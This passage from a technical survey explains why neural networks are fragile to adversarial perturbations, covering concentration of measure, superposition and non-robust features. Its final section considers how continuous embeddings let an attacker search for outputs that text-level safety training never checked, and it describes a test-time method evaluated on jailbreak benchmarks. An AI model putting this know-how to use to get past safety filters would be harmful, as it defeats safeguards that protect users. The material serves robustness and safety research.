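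The boundary in this calculation is the true one, so even a perfect filter on the finished images would leave these distances unchanged.

The distance also holds only for the worst direction. If the unsafe points lie beyond one flat plane, a step of 4.75 units straight toward the plane is enough to reach them from half of all starting points. A random step of the same length typically moves only about 0.04 units toward or away from the plane. A user who draws fresh random vectors still gets an unsafe output once in a million draws, so the result matters mainly if someone can search for the worst direction.

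Latent vectors that are close together can still produce very different images. The images can differ by as much as 4.75L, where L is the generator's Lipschitz constant. If we scale the images as before, this maximum is under 4% of an image's typical length when L is 1. When L is 20, it is about 74%, and the two images may have little in common. The latent distances hold for any generator with Gaussian latent vectors, smooth or not, but the claim that a safe image has a nearly identical unsafe one requires a small L.

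### Related results that need no generator

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies the same inequality to noisy copies of a single photograph. Each copy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, so the distribution is Gaussian by construction. If a model misclassifies a share μ < ½ of these copies, half of all copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an image it misclassifies. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, a noisy CIFAR-10 image is typically 5.54 units from the original, but half of the noisy images are within 0.23 units of an error.

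Ford and colleagues measured both quantities for five networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using PGD to look for the nearest error. The measured distances were close to the maximum the inequality allows, much closer than for generated images. However, this result describes the area around noisy images rather than clean ones.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tests whether a network can tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. A network trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions made no errors on 20 million new ones. A version of PGD that stayed on the sphere still found errors, on average 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

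Gilmer and colleagues then proved that for any model that misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n in n dimensions. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10. They trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to this limit. On this task, increasing that distance substantially therefore requires a much lower error rate.

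The theorem applies only to models that make at least some errors. A network with quadratic units, which suit the task, learned a perfect solution when trained on unlimited data. When it was trained on only a million examples, its error rate was too low to measure, but its decision boundary was in the wrong place along most of the 500 axes. It still classified typical points correctly because the errors along different axes cancelled out.

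Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the need for errors. They treat an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1 as a point in a cube with sides of length 1, and they assume that each class is spread out, with a probability density never above some number U. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, correct a misprint in the theorem's exponent. In the corrected form, if a classifier assigns a class at most half of the cube, a random member of that class is either misclassified already or within ℓ2 distance ε of another class, with a probability of at least

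1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

For a class spread evenly over half the cube, U is 2, and at ε = 1 the probability is 98.6%. The cube for CIFAR-10 images has a diagonal of 55, so a distance of 1 is short. The theorem holds even for a perfect classifier. It gives the same formula for the ℓ∞ norm, but the result is uninformative there because the lower bound on the probability is negative at the usual budget of 8/255.

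Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the cube theorem to attacks that must reach one chosen class, which is closer to the safety case. By their formula, targeting a region that fills a millionth of the cube adds about 2.1 units to the required distance. As the dimension grows, this extra distance becomes negligible compared with the size of an ordinary attack that has a fixed error per pixel.

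They also describe a 2018 theorem by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody that covers a wide range of spaces where measure concentrates, including the uniform cube. Like the result for spheres, it applies to any classifier with some errors and shows that most correctly classified points lie near a misclassified one.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for the set of all rotations of a space to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at any constant depth. These networks are untrained, so bad training data can't be the cause.

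### Are real images spread out enough?

Except for the results on noise and random networks, these theorems depend on how the data are distributed, and natural images may not meet their assumptions. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) observe that people recognise images fairly robustly, so some robust classifier evidently exists. They ask what properties the data must have for such a classifier to be possible.

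A classifier can withstand small changes to nearly all of its data only if at least one class is mostly packed into a tiny region. Suppose a classifier withstands every ℓ2 change of up to ε on all but a share δ of the data. Then at least one class must have at least 1 − δ of its points in a region of volume at most C · exp(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions and C is the volume the classifier assigns to that class. This is because in high dimensions nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its surface, so the part more than ε from the surface is tiny.

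Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because "concentration of measure" means something else. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it "localised".

Localisation alone isn't enough for robustness, since two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class has its own region and few points of any class fall within 2ε of another class's region. In one of their examples, two classes lie on a sphere. The first class's points have distances from a fixed point P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the second class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. An attack that moves points by at most 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of the first class into the second class's region, however many dimensions the sphere has. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee here because the density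 U for the first class is infinite.

Gilmer and colleagues found a sign of this in handwritten digits, which vary much more along a few directions than along the rest. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of digits but is, on average, 6.59 away from a digit. The average distance to the errors of a real network with a 0.7% error rate was only 1.3. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) presents a way to estimate concentration of measure from data samples instead of a generator, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that such estimates have covered only small images, so the question remains open for larger photographs.

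They therefore built three collections of larger images (vegetable seeds, food, and pictures from ten AI image generators), each at several resolutions. They estimated the volume of a class from the smallest box that contains its images and is aligned with the directions in which those images vary most. For the seeds, the average volume was e^(−0.80n) at 32 by 32 pixels and e^(−2.91n) at 96 by 96. With volumes this small, Shafahi and colleagues' guarantee is not useful at realistic perturbation sizes.

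The volumes are rough estimates. Images of 96 by 96 pixels have 27,648 dimensions, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had only 300 original images for each seed class, which they flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered to get 30,000. With barely more images than dimensions, the box is bound to be very thin in some directions, which may explain some of the apparent shrinkage at higher resolution.

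Attacks on classifiers got easier at higher resolution, which suggests that localisation isn't enough to protect them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 16 models per resolution on each collection, including models with defences, and measured the mean squared error per pixel value needed to fool a model on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As images grew from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400, the error needed to fool the most robust model at each resolution fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures.

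Although the error per pixel fell for food, the corresponding ℓ2 length of the perturbation rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. The attack still became smaller relative to the image, because the larger images have 39 times as many values, which makes an image's ℓ2 length grow about sixfold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the structure of the data or the design of the networks. Shafahi and colleagues had already argued that the data distribution matters more than the number of dimensions, and gave an example of a class of images for which higher dimension does not in itself limit robustness.

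Fawzi and colleagues also applied their theorem to people, who are classifiers too. If natural images came from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space, small perturbations would fool people as well. So if human vision is robust to small perturbations, natural images have no such generator. At 100 latent dimensions, the bound still permits fairly large distances, so they saw no contradiction with human robustness, but they expected that one might appear at higher dimensions. They also questioned whether human vision is that robust, since some perturbations may fool people.

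The objection about natural images does not fully apply to the one-in-a-million calculation, because there the designer chose the Gaussian distribution, which describes the latent vectors. If safe and unsafe pictures form tiny, well-separated regions among all possible images, a generator with many latent dimensions can reproduce them only if its output changes very quickly or jumps somewhere in the latent space. The latent vectors on either side of that change are still close together.

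### Ways around the theorem

A designer could use fewer latent dimensions. With d = 10, a typical latent vector is about 3.1 units long, so a distance of 4.75 units is no real constraint, but the generator has fewer independent ways to vary its pictures. Switching to a different simple distribution helps less. Fawzi and colleagues note that their results extend easily to latent coordinates drawn uniformly from −1 to 1.

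The generator could also be less smooth. Fawzi and colleagues allow ω to stay above zero even at tiny distances, so their theorem covers generators that jump between separate groups of images, but for these it can't guarantee that two classes are closer together than the size of the jump. A jump at the safety boundary would make safe and unsafe images clearly different, which would help a filter. It would not help against someone who can change the latent vector, because a small change could still cross the jump. Adding a jump also goes against normal practice, because researchers take gradual changes between generated images as evidence that a generator has learned well.

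Fawzi and colleagues suggest conditional generators, which use a different generating function for each class, as an example of generators that aren't smooth overall. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) proved upper limits on robustness for data from conditional generators too, in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*. On two common image collections, these limits were far above what the best robust models achieved, so they constrained little in practice.

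Finally, the generator might have no unsafe outputs at all, in which case the set A is empty and the inequality gives no distance. Making unsafe outputs rare helps much less. If one point in a trillion gives an unsafe output, half of all points are still within 7.03 units of such a point, which is 5.5% of the typical length in 16,384 dimensions. Random sampling can't confirm that there are no unsafe outputs. Gilmer and colleagues' network classified 20 million random points without an error, but there were still errors close to typical points.

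## Why are trained networks more fragile than the geometry requires?

Trained networks are much more fragile than the limits for smooth generators require. On generated CIFAR-10 images, the decision boundary of an ordinary Wide ResNet was 500 times closer than the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues requires. If the changed image must also come from the generator, the boundary is still 17 times closer than required. Letting the attacker use any image brings it closer by a further factor of 30.

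The geometry does not require that second factor. Any classifier can be given a first step that replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can produce. Suppose an attacker adds a change v to a generated image x. The altered image is ‖v‖ away from x, so the generated image nearest to it is at most ‖v‖ away from it, and therefore at most 2‖v‖ from x. The attacker succeeds only if 2‖v‖ is at least the distance from x to a generated image of another class. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that the smallest successful free change is then at least half as long as the smallest one confined to generated images. For this Wide ResNet, the boundary would then be about 15 times as far away as they measured.

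Ordinary training evidently doesn't find boundaries like that. The three main explanations are that the regions a network assigns to its classes are far too large, that the network stores more features than it has room for, and that it uses patterns in the data that people don't use.

### Regions that spread far beyond the data

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) starts from the codimension of the data, which is the number of dimensions of the surrounding space minus the number of dimensions of the data. A sheet of paper in a room has codimension 1. If photographs of cats vary in about 20 independent ways, their codimension in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images is about 3,050.

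Training rewards a network for being correct on this thin set. Resisting every change of length up to ε is harder because the network must also be correct everywhere within distance ε of the set, and that region extends in all 3,072 dimensions.

One experiment placed two concentric circles, of radius 1 and 3, in spaces with more and more dimensions. Each circle had 1,000 random training points, which gave the networks ample data. The best boundary lies 1 unit from both circles, but as the number of dimensions rose, attacks on the trained networks succeeded more easily. In this setup, every training point is zero along the extra dimensions, so the gradient for the weights on those inputs is also zero and the weights keep their random initial values. An attacker can exploit all of these weights at once by changing the input along the extra dimensions.

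With codimension 1, 88% of the attacks pointed within 10° of perpendicular to the circle, and for codimensions 10, 100 and 500 the shares were 97%, 96% and 93%. Only the shares for codimensions 1 and 10 are far above chance. A random direction would fall within 10° of perpendicular about 11% of the time with codimension 1, 41% with codimension 10 and 92% with codimension 100. The chance rate rises because nearly every direction is close to perpendicular when the codimension is high.

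High codimension makes fragility possible but doesn't force it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell took points altered to fool neural networks and gave them to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. It classified essentially all of them correctly at every codimension. When training points lie densely on a surface, the region closest to each one extends far out at right angles to the surface, so the classifier labels the surrounding empty space sensibly. The test was easy, though, because the attacks had targeted the networks. On handwritten digits, an attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier did fool it, but the altered digits began to look like the digits it mistook them for.

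Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how far a network's classes extend into the empty space. They define a perceptual manifold as the set of all inputs that a network assigns to one class with a probability above some threshold, usually 0.9. To draw a sample from the "cat" manifold of a CIFAR-10 network, they

1. fill an image with random noise, each value drawn evenly between 0 and 1;
2. change the image along the gradient that raises the probability of "cat";
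3. clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1;
4. repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability passes the threshold.

They measure the dimension of a set of samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their main axes:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If ten axes have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, because one axis has most of the variance. The second measure compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. The second distance is typically twice the first in one dimension, 7% longer in ten dimensions, and 0.14% longer in 500 dimensions. This measure underestimates the dimension when samples are sparse, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their values for networks as lower bounds.

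| Model and input size | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, natural images | Neighbour measure, network | Neighbour measure, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Wide ResNet, 3,072 values | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", 3,072 values | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, scene descriptions, 150,528 values | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

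CLIP has no fixed classes, so the manifold for a caption is the set of all images that score above 0.6 against it. This threshold is strict, since real photographs score about 0.3 against a vague caption and noise scores about 0.25. Sampled images that scored above the threshold still looked like noise, and the manifold for a string of random letters was as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

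Volume tends to grow exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential. A network confidently assigns a class to exponentially many images that people would not put in that class. The researchers propose this mismatch as the origin of adversarial examples. If the "cat" region extends through nearly all of image space, every image of a dog or an aeroplane is close to part of that region.

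To connect dimension with distance, they replace the manifold with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the D-dimensional cube of images. The squared difference between two random values between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the D − d dimensions that the ellipsoid lacks add (D − d)/6 to its squared distance from a random point. A second term accounts for points that lie beyond the ellipsoid's ends. In simulations with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

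A squared distance of 50 is still far too long to explain an adversarial perturbation, since the usual budget of 8/255 on every value has a squared length of only 3. The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but something else must make the boundary as close as it is. High dimension also doesn't imply large size. A tiny ball in the middle of the cube has a participation ratio of 3,072 but lies far from almost every point in the cube.

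The better evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness, most of them trained on perturbed images. Networks whose manifolds had fewer dimensions had higher robust accuracy, and random points lay further from their manifolds. The squared distance from a random point to the manifold rose from near zero for the largest manifolds to about 600 for the smallest. Nobody had trained these networks to have small manifolds. A network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios, a measure of dimension, between 1,397 and 3,016, and samples from its manifolds looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratios for horse, dog and deer were 140, 133 and 80, and people could recognise the samples. Even the most robust networks averaged about 250, compared with about 10 for photographs, and the main axes of their manifolds matched those of real images barely better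 than chance.

However, the sampling starts from noise, and with enough samples the noise alone would have a participation ratio of 3,072. If a network is so fragile that a tiny change turns any noise image into a confident "cat", the samples are still almost entirely noise, and their participation ratio is close to that of the noise. If the sampling started from photographs of trucks instead, the samples would be trucks with invisible changes, and their participation ratio would presumably be close to 10. For a fragile network, then, the figure of 3,060 mostly shows that a "cat" region lies close to every noise image, which is a form of the fragility we wanted to explain.

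The procedure does not always produce a high figure, since the same starting noise led to ratios near 100 in some classes of the most robust network. Salvatore and colleagues also measured the distances starting from photographs instead of noise. The distances were slightly shorter but ranked the networks in much the same order, so regions that come close to noise also come close to real images. This supports the claim that fragile networks have regions that reach nearly everywhere, but it doesn't show that high dimension causes the fragility. Training on attacks pushes boundaries away from images, which by itself would make the samples travel further and lower the measured dimension.

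### Features that share directions

Interpretability researchers often describe a layer's activations as a sum of features, each with its own direction in the layer's space and a strength that depends on the input. An n-dimensional space has at most n directions at right angles to one another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can store more than n features by letting the directions overlap, which they call superposition. This works when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, so two overlapping features seldom interfere with each other.

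One of their networks had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon, 72° apart.

The drawback is interference, meaning that the presence of one feature changes the readings of others. Suppose the five directions have length 1 and are numbered in order around the pentagon, and each feature is read by projecting the activations onto its direction. One unit of feature 3 then changes the reading of feature 2 by cos 72° = 0.31 and the reading of feature 1 by cos 144° = −0.81. This shifts the difference between the two readings by 1.12 in favour of feature 2, whereas one unit of feature 2 itself would shift it by only 0.69.

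Now suppose the network has to name the strongest feature in the input, and the input contains one unit of feature 1. The readings are 1 for feature 1 and 0.31 for feature 2. If we add slightly more than 0.62 units of feature 3, the reading of feature 2 becomes the highest. The network then answers "2", although the input contains none of feature 2 and feature 1 is still the strongest.

An attacker can use a smaller change by spreading it over all the features that interfere. The shortest change that makes readings 1 and 2 equal adds −0.14, 0.14, 0.22, 0 and −0.22 units of the five features. Its length is 0.37, and it leaves 0.86 units of feature 1 in the input. If the five features had separate directions, readings 1 and 2 would be equal only when features 1 and 2 were equal. Making those features equal takes a change of length 0.71, which also changes the correct answer.

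Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, turned this idea into a prediction about attacks. Their test network receives evidence for k classes, compresses it into m dimensions with a matrix W, and computes a score for each class from its own weight vector w. The correct answer is the class with the most total evidence, so they can recompute it after any perturbation. For an ℓ2 budget, they prove that the change that most favours class b over class a is proportional to

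Wᵀ(w_b − w_a).

Each input value therefore changes in proportion to the overlap between its own direction and the difference between the two class vectors, even if it carries evidence for a third class. The cosine similarity between the perturbations this formula predicts and those PGD found, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions it was zero.

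These high similarities are weaker evidence than they seem. The network is linear, so the gradient of b's lead over a is exactly Wᵀ(w_b − w_a), and PGD follows gradients. Other experiments test the explanation more strictly. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and none of the 1,000 attacks at each budget produced an adversarial example. With the number of dimensions fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as Stevinson and colleagues added classes. When they kept one class at right angles to the others during training, attacks between the remaining classes did not perturb its inputs.

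They then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on four collections of photographs and put a narrow layer before the final class scores. If interference guides the attacks, a perturbation that changes the network's answer from "truck" to "car" should also move the scores of unrelated classes, by amounts that depend on how much the class vectors overlap. In one example, it lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". For classes other than the original and the target, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 in CIFAR-10 networks with a layer of 2 dimensions and 0.16 in those with 10, one for each class. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

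The networks with the narrowest layers, where the mechanism was clearest, were also poor classifiers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59% with 2 dimensions and 89% with 10. Stevinson and colleagues therefore removed the narrow layer and used stronger weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps weights small. As the penalty rose, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Heavy compression can therefore happen even when the architecture doesn't force it. Many deployed models also have fewer dimensions than outputs. ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions, and Llama 3 8B, a language model, scores more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096.

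Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, reached a bolder conclusion from similar toy models, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They controlled the amount of superposition by making the features more or less sparse. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network stored features as pairs pointing in opposite directions. They also ran the experiment in reverse, training toy networks on attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension, and in the pair of networks they compared closely, the mean interference was about half as large.

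The evidence from real networks is less direct because nobody can count their features. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few learned features at a time. They expected it to do worse on layers with more superposition. It rebuilt activations more accurately for robust versions of ResNet18 than for the ordinary version, which fits their account. PGD perturbations also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage of the network as clean images did. But robust networks might have simpler activations for some other reason, and simpler activations are easier to rebuild whether or not features overlap. Gorton and Lewis could not think of such a reason, though the smaller manifolds that Salvatore and colleagues measured could be one.

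Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is sufficient to cause them, and their results support this more cautious claim. A ten-class network with ten or more dimensions just before its class scores has room to represent its classes with little overlap, yet ordinary CIFAR-10 networks of this kind still have zero robust accuracy. Features in earlier layers may overlap, but researchers would have to find those features to test this.

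### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that a network may be fragile because it relies on faint patterns in photographs that people can't see but that predict the class well. Training only for accuracy does not discourage the network from using these patterns. The other two explanations treat the fragility as a fault in what the network learned.

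They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, which means the sign of f(x) tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker applies the worst allowed change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful, but an attacker can cancel or reverse its connection with the label using allowed changes.

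A small calculation shows how such a feature takes over. Suppose each image has two measurements. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The first alone gives the right class 97.7% of the time, and the second alone errs about three times in ten million. The most accurate rule weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance:

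score = 4 × first + 250 × second.

For a typical member of the positive class, the score is 4 + 25 = 29. The weight vector's length is about 250, so the distance to the boundary is 29/250, or 0.12. A rule that used only the first measurement would have its boundary 1 unit away, but would make far more errors. One reason ordinary training produces scores that are so steep compared with their margins is that the most accurate classifier has to be steep along a faint pattern if that pattern is reliable enough.

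To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which all the labels look wrong:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class, say "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. To a person it is still a dog.
3. Label the result "cat" and add it to the new training set.
4. Train a new network from scratch on this set alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

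If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network would learn nothing useful about real cats. Ilyas and colleagues chose the new class at random in one version of the set and by a fixed rule in the other, such as turning every dog into a "cat". The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned from the visible shapes would call real dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong.

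| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy, so the new network learned to recognise real cats by training on images of dogs with invisible changes. Under the fixed rule, it did so even though the visible shapes in its training images were always paired with the wrong label.

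Ilyas and colleagues note two complications. Gabriel Goh found that the perturbations leak traces of visible features into the randomly labelled set, which explains a small part of the accuracy there. Under the fixed rule, visible features point to the wrong answer, so leakage is less likely to explain the 43.7%. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn a good classifier. Some adversarial examples are therefore errors with no useful pattern behind them, and the relabelling experiment doesn't measure how common they are.

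In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the faint patterns instead. They took a network that already resisted attacks and rebuilt each training image to produce the same response in the network's last internal layer as the original had. They started each rebuild from an unrelated photograph, so patterns that the robust network didn't use would no longer match the label. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness, even though the training included no attacks. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network to rebuild the images, the newly trained network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Changing the training images can therefore change a network's robustness even when the training method stays the same.

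### Why one perturbation fools several networks

Any explanation of the fragility should also account for transfer, the fact that a perturbation made for one network often works on another.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that some transfer is unavoidable for images from a smooth generator. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the generated images, and neither has a class that covers much more than half of them. Then the share of images for which a single change of length η or less alters both classifiers' labels is at least

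1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2) − 2δ.

This is their bound for a single classifier minus 2δ, because the same perturbation must fool both classifiers. If each classifier errs on 2.5% of images, they disagree on at most 5%, so δ = 0.05. At η = 2L, the guarantee then drops from 83% to 73%.

This theorem does not explain the transfer observed in practice, because it concerns changes of the same length as those in the single-classifier theorem. Trained networks fail under far shorter changes, for which the formula guarantees nothing. Overlarge regions wouldn't predict such transfer either. If each network's "cat" region comes close to every dog image, both networks are easy to fool, but a short change that reaches one network's region may not reach the other's.

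Under superposition, a perturbation should transfer between two networks that arrange their features alike. Stevinson and colleagues prove that rotating all the feature directions together makes no difference, because the attack depends only on the angles between them. They tested the prediction by changing how often the features in their synthetic data occurred together. When features occurred independently, networks with different random starts could settle on different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. The rate rose to 33% when features occurred in pairs, and to 98% when the data linked all the features in a ring and the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement. Their vision transformers also developed similar patterns of overlap from different random starts, with related classes such as cat and dog closer together.

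Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on similar photographs learn many of the same faint patterns, so reversing one of these patterns affects both networks. They attacked a ResNet-50, relabelled the perturbed images by the fixed rule, and used them to train five other architectures. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples after ordinary training. Nakkiran's result fits this explanation, since he deliberately made adversarial examples that did not transfer, and other networks learned nothing from them.

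The two accounts are compatible. The data determines which features occur together, so two networks trained on similar data could develop both the same faint patterns and the same overlaps.

### What would tell the explanations apart

In all three explanations, the attacker exploits directions in which natural images hardly vary but the network's scores change quickly. Codimension is the number of directions in which the images hardly vary. Interference and faint patterns explain why the scores change quickly along some of them.

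Either of these two mechanisms can make a network fragile without the other. In the calculation with two measurements, no features share a direction, but the classifier is still fragile. In the pentagon, each feature is robust to small changes, and the network is fragile only because it represents five of them in two dimensions. How much each mechanism contributes in a photograph classifier has to be measured.

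The relabelling experiment counts against one version of the first explanation. If a network's "cat" region were large merely because training left parts of it unconstrained, the perturbations that lead into it should carry no information about real cats, and a new network trained on the perturbed images could not reach 63.3% accuracy. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can explain this result, because a perturbation switches on mixtures of features that are useful in their own right, so another network can learn from it. If they are right, a network should learn less from the relabelled images the more its arrangement of features differs from the first network's, whereas the arrangement should not matter if the images simply contain true but faint patterns.

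Comparing ordinary networks with robust ones won't show which explanation is right, because training on attacks seems to shrink the regions, reduce the interference and discourage the use of faint patterns all at once. Salvatore and colleagues argue that reliance on faint patterns can't explain why the entire manifold of a robust network has fewer dimensions. But when a network stops responding to faint patterns, it is harder to turn noise into an input that the network confidently labels "cat", and its samples would lose dimensions for that reason alone.

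Experiments that change one factor at a time could help identify the main cause of this fragility. One experiment would penalise the size of a network's regions, without training it on attacks, and test whether robust accuracy rises. Another would give a network enough dimensions to store every feature separately while training it on the same photographs. The network should become much more robust if superposition is the main cause, but stay about as fragile if faint patterns are. Gorton and Lewis wanted to run this second kind of experiment on ResNet18, but no method yet exists for controlling superposition in a real network.

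## What changes when a language model's tokens become continuous vectors?

The fragile networks discussed so far took images as input, which anyone can change by tiny amounts. A language model can also compute an output for any point in embedding space, but text can reach only the isolated points that belong to tokens. Safety training normally uses text, so it checks the model's behaviour only at those points.

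### How much of the space can text reach?

Take a prompt of 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 128,000 and embeddings with 4,096 dimensions, roughly the sizes for Llama 3 8B. Choosing one token out of 128,000 is worth log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits, so the whole prompt is worth

20 × 16.97 ≈ 340 bits,

which makes about 10¹⁰² possible prompts. The embeddings of the same prompt have

20 × 4,096 = 81,920

coordinates, and each can take any value. Even if the computer stores each coordinate with only 16 bits, that is 1.3 million bits.

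This comparison doesn't measure how much more control an attacker gets from embeddings. Coordinates that don't affect the output add no control, just as moving parallel to the toy classifier's boundary didn't change its output. The 340-bit limit is also loose, since the 10¹⁰² prompts include every possible 20-token request and choosing between refusing and answering takes only one bit.

Continuous inputs make adversarial perturbations easier to find. Someone who controls the embeddings can change them slightly, check whether the output moved in the intended direction, and repeat. Swapping whole tokens doesn't allow this gradual search.

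### Changes too small to alter any token

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) makes a model's replies safer by slightly changing the prompt's embeddings, without changing the model's weights. The method generates a reply, and OpenAI's moderation classifier scores it from 0 to 1 for 13 kinds of harm. If the highest score is below 0.1, the method keeps the reply. Otherwise it adds random noise to eight copies of the prompt's embeddings, scores the reply to each copy, and uses the differences to estimate which direction lowers the score. It then moves the embeddings a fixed distance in that direction and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

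They tested five models on 2,000 harmful requests disguised by role play or other framing (from WildJailbreak) and 400 plain harmful requests (from HarmBench). The table shows how many prompts led to replies that the moderation classifier flagged.

| Model | Disguised requests, before | After | Plain requests, before | After | Average rounds, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 1.2 |
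| Qwen3 14B | 165 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 218 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini 4B | 126 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 | 59 | 42 | 14 | 5.7 |

Contrary to the abstract, the method can neutralise every flagged response for only four of the five models. For the exception, Gemma 3, Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that either its embeddings have too few dimensions (1,152) to contain a safe direction nearby, or its existing safety training, which the method amplifies, is too limited for any nearby point to give a harmless reply.

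The harm scores did not rise for any model on 210 harmless prompts that resemble the disguised ones. The classifier scores only harm, so this result doesn't show whether the answers stayed useful. The same classifier guided the changes and scored the results, so a reply that was harmful in a way it doesn't detect would count as a success.

Every changed embedding still decoded to its original token, meaning that no other token's vector was closer. The region where a token's vector is the nearest is called its cell. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that about 100,000 tokens are so sparse in a space of over a thousand dimensions that each cell is large compared with the steps the researchers took.

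Staying inside a cell is a weak restriction, though. Suppose all embeddings had the same length and pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions. A random change ten times as long as the embedding itself would usually leave the same token nearest, because it would hardly move toward any other token. A change aimed straight at another token would leave the cell after moving about 0.7 times the embedding's length. Real embeddings cluster, so their cells are smaller than this, but a change that still decodes to the same token isn't necessarily small.

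The steps in the experiment seem to have been small. For Llama 3.1, each step was 1.3 long over the whole prompt, or about 0.11 per token for a prompt of average length. One of the comparison methods, RESTA, adds random noise to the embeddings and takes a majority vote among the replies. Its noise was about 5.1 long per token, nearly fifty times as long, yet 199 of the 218 flagged replies remained.

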